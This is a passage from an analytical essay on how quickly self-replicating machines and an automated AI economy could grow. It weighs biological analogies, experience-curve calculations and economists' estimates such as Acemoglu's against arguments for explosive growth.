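Sunlight therefore permits Drexler's hourly doubling only for a layer about a micron thick that does little besides copy itself. Algae, likewise, can sustain two-hour doublings on sunlight only while they form an extremely thin layer. A machine with a millimetre-thick layer of working parts behind its collector would take weeks to double.

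Binder expects nanomachines that store power overnight and send it across a country to take weeks to double, because they still need batteries and conductors and are limited by the energy of chemical bonds. If they did everything locally, the thickness of the collector would set the limit, and Binder can't rule out the energy supply doubling in several days.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite a much faster estimate by Freitas, who calculated that micron-sized machines living on sunlight and air could multiply enough to block out the sky in under three days. Freitas regarded this as the fastest possible case, but Yudkowsky and Soares found that his calculation relied on a mistaken assumption from *Nanosystems*, that a single radiation strike would disable a machine. They put the real limit anywhere from three hours to thirty days. These machines would spread across the planet without producing anything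 people want, so their speed is a poor guide to economic growth.

### Can anyone design them in time?

Forethought supports its final speeds with experience curves, which show how costs fall as production grows. Across the whole economy, production has to double about three times to halve the cost. Hardware takes 1–2.5 doublings, energy takes 2–10, and computer chips take only 0.2. The one estimate for robots is 1, from an investment firm that published no raw data. Forethought's own estimate for robots is one to five doublings. If robots cost half as much to make, they can copy themselves twice as fast.

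Suppose the first doubling takes a year and it takes n doublings to halve the cost. The doubling that follows k earlier ones then takes 2^(−k/n) years. Adding up all the doublings gives a finite total:

1 + 2^(−1/n) + 2^(−2/n) + … = 1 / (1 − 2^(−1/n)) years

The world has made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, so reaching Forethought's limit of 10¹⁴ would take about 30 doublings.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost (n) | Time for 30 doublings | Doubling time at the end |
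|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.6 years | 6 days |
| 3 | 4.8 years | 9 hours |
| 1 | 2 years | 0.03 seconds |

The 0.03 seconds in the last row is absurd, because light travels only about 9,000 kilometres in that time, less than the diameter of the Earth. Forethought includes this result as its aggressive case, but it mainly shows that experience curves have to flatten somewhere. The calculation doesn't show where, so days or weeks seem plausible mostly because of the biological figures.

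How far the doubling time falls also depends on the starting point. Humanoid robots are a tiny part of the world's machinery, so they have far more room to multiply than power plants or steel mills do. Forethought estimates that world energy use could grow by three to four orders of magnitude. With that much room and n at 3, the doubling time falls from a year to about 25 days, rather than to nine hours. With n at 5, it falls only to about 73 days. Forethought calls this a major uncertainty because one kind of equipment that improves slowly could hold up everything else.

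A commenter argued that superintelligent AI would learn more from each robot it built, which would make the curve steeper. The reply was that learning ten times as much per robot would give a single jump, because the AI would reach a given speed with a tenth as many robots and costs would then fall at the usual rate. The two came closer to agreeing that human engineers might hit a plateau that a more capable designer could pass.

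Yudkowsky and Soares cite the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 lecture on miniaturization as an example of sound forecasting from biology. Feynman proposed storing a bit of information in 100 atoms, knowing that DNA uses about 50. Computers have since become vastly smaller, as he expected, but commercial memory still hasn't matched DNA's density 67 years later. The lecture is good evidence that biological performance is a floor for what engineering can achieve, but this delay is a reason to be cautious about using that floor to predict dates.

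Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to shorten such delays greatly, because they see designing nanotechnology as mostly a thinking problem with a fairly short testing phase. The mining and insect examples suggest that some tests can't be rushed. Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that a technology allowed by physics may be beyond the first AIs smarter than people, and their book's main argument doesn't depend on it.

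### The economists' case for slower growth

Many economists expect AI to have effects far smaller than any of this. The most cited estimate is Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each one. About 20% of tasks are exposed to AI, and firms could profitably automate about 23% of those within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all tasks. Savings average 27% of labour costs, or about 14.4% of total costs:

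0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

Productivity would therefore rise by about 0.66% over ten years, and GDP by roughly 1%.

Binder criticizes an analysis that appears to be Acemoglu's for essentially freezing AI at its 2023 abilities for a decade. That is a fair objection to using the analysis as a forecast for advanced AI, and AI systems have since taken on many tasks that the estimate left out. But Acemoglu was asking what AI of that kind would do by the early 2030s. His paper is not about an economy in which machines do all the work, so it can't refute the argument from organisms, which assumes such an economy.

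In *The Great Inflection?*, an Asterisk debate about explosive growth, Matt Clancy argues that several transformative technologies have arrived since the first Industrial Revolution without causing such growth. He accepts that some Asian economies have grown at double-digit rates while catching up, and sees this as a reason to give explosive growth some chance. But people don't usually credit those accelerations to a sudden influx of intelligence.

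Binder answers that earlier technologies still needed workers, whom nobody could manufacture. An economy that builds its own workers can grow without new ideas by making more of everything. Electricity and computers did not make this possible, but the answer assumes that machines can do every task that growth requires, which is the third premise. Binder also argues that the uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive is much larger than the few years its diffusion, or spread, might take.

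Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Binder's growth rates are for physical output, such as steel, machines and electricity, while economists usually mean GDP, which weights each product by its price. When machines become cheap, people spend a larger share of their income on things that remain scarce, such as live music or human care, which economists call cost disease. Suppose physical goods make up 20% of spending, their output doubles ten times, and everything else stays the same. Under a common assumption that spending shares stay fixed, GDP rises by a factor of:

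1,024^0.2 = 4

If the output of goods doubles every year for ten years, GDP grows by about 15% per year. If the share of spending on goods falls, GDP grows more slowly. A forecast of modest GDP growth can therefore be compatible with very fast growth in factories, and factory growth matters more for military power.

Fast growth also requires owners to reinvest what they produce rather than consume it. People now consume about 80% of what they produce, and a Forethought author acknowledged that robots would double about five times more slowly if this continued. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, and expects competition between countries and companies to push the share higher. Flies reinvest nearly everything, because selection favours the ones that leave the most offspring. The owners of an automated economy would have to do the same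 only if a rival did it first.
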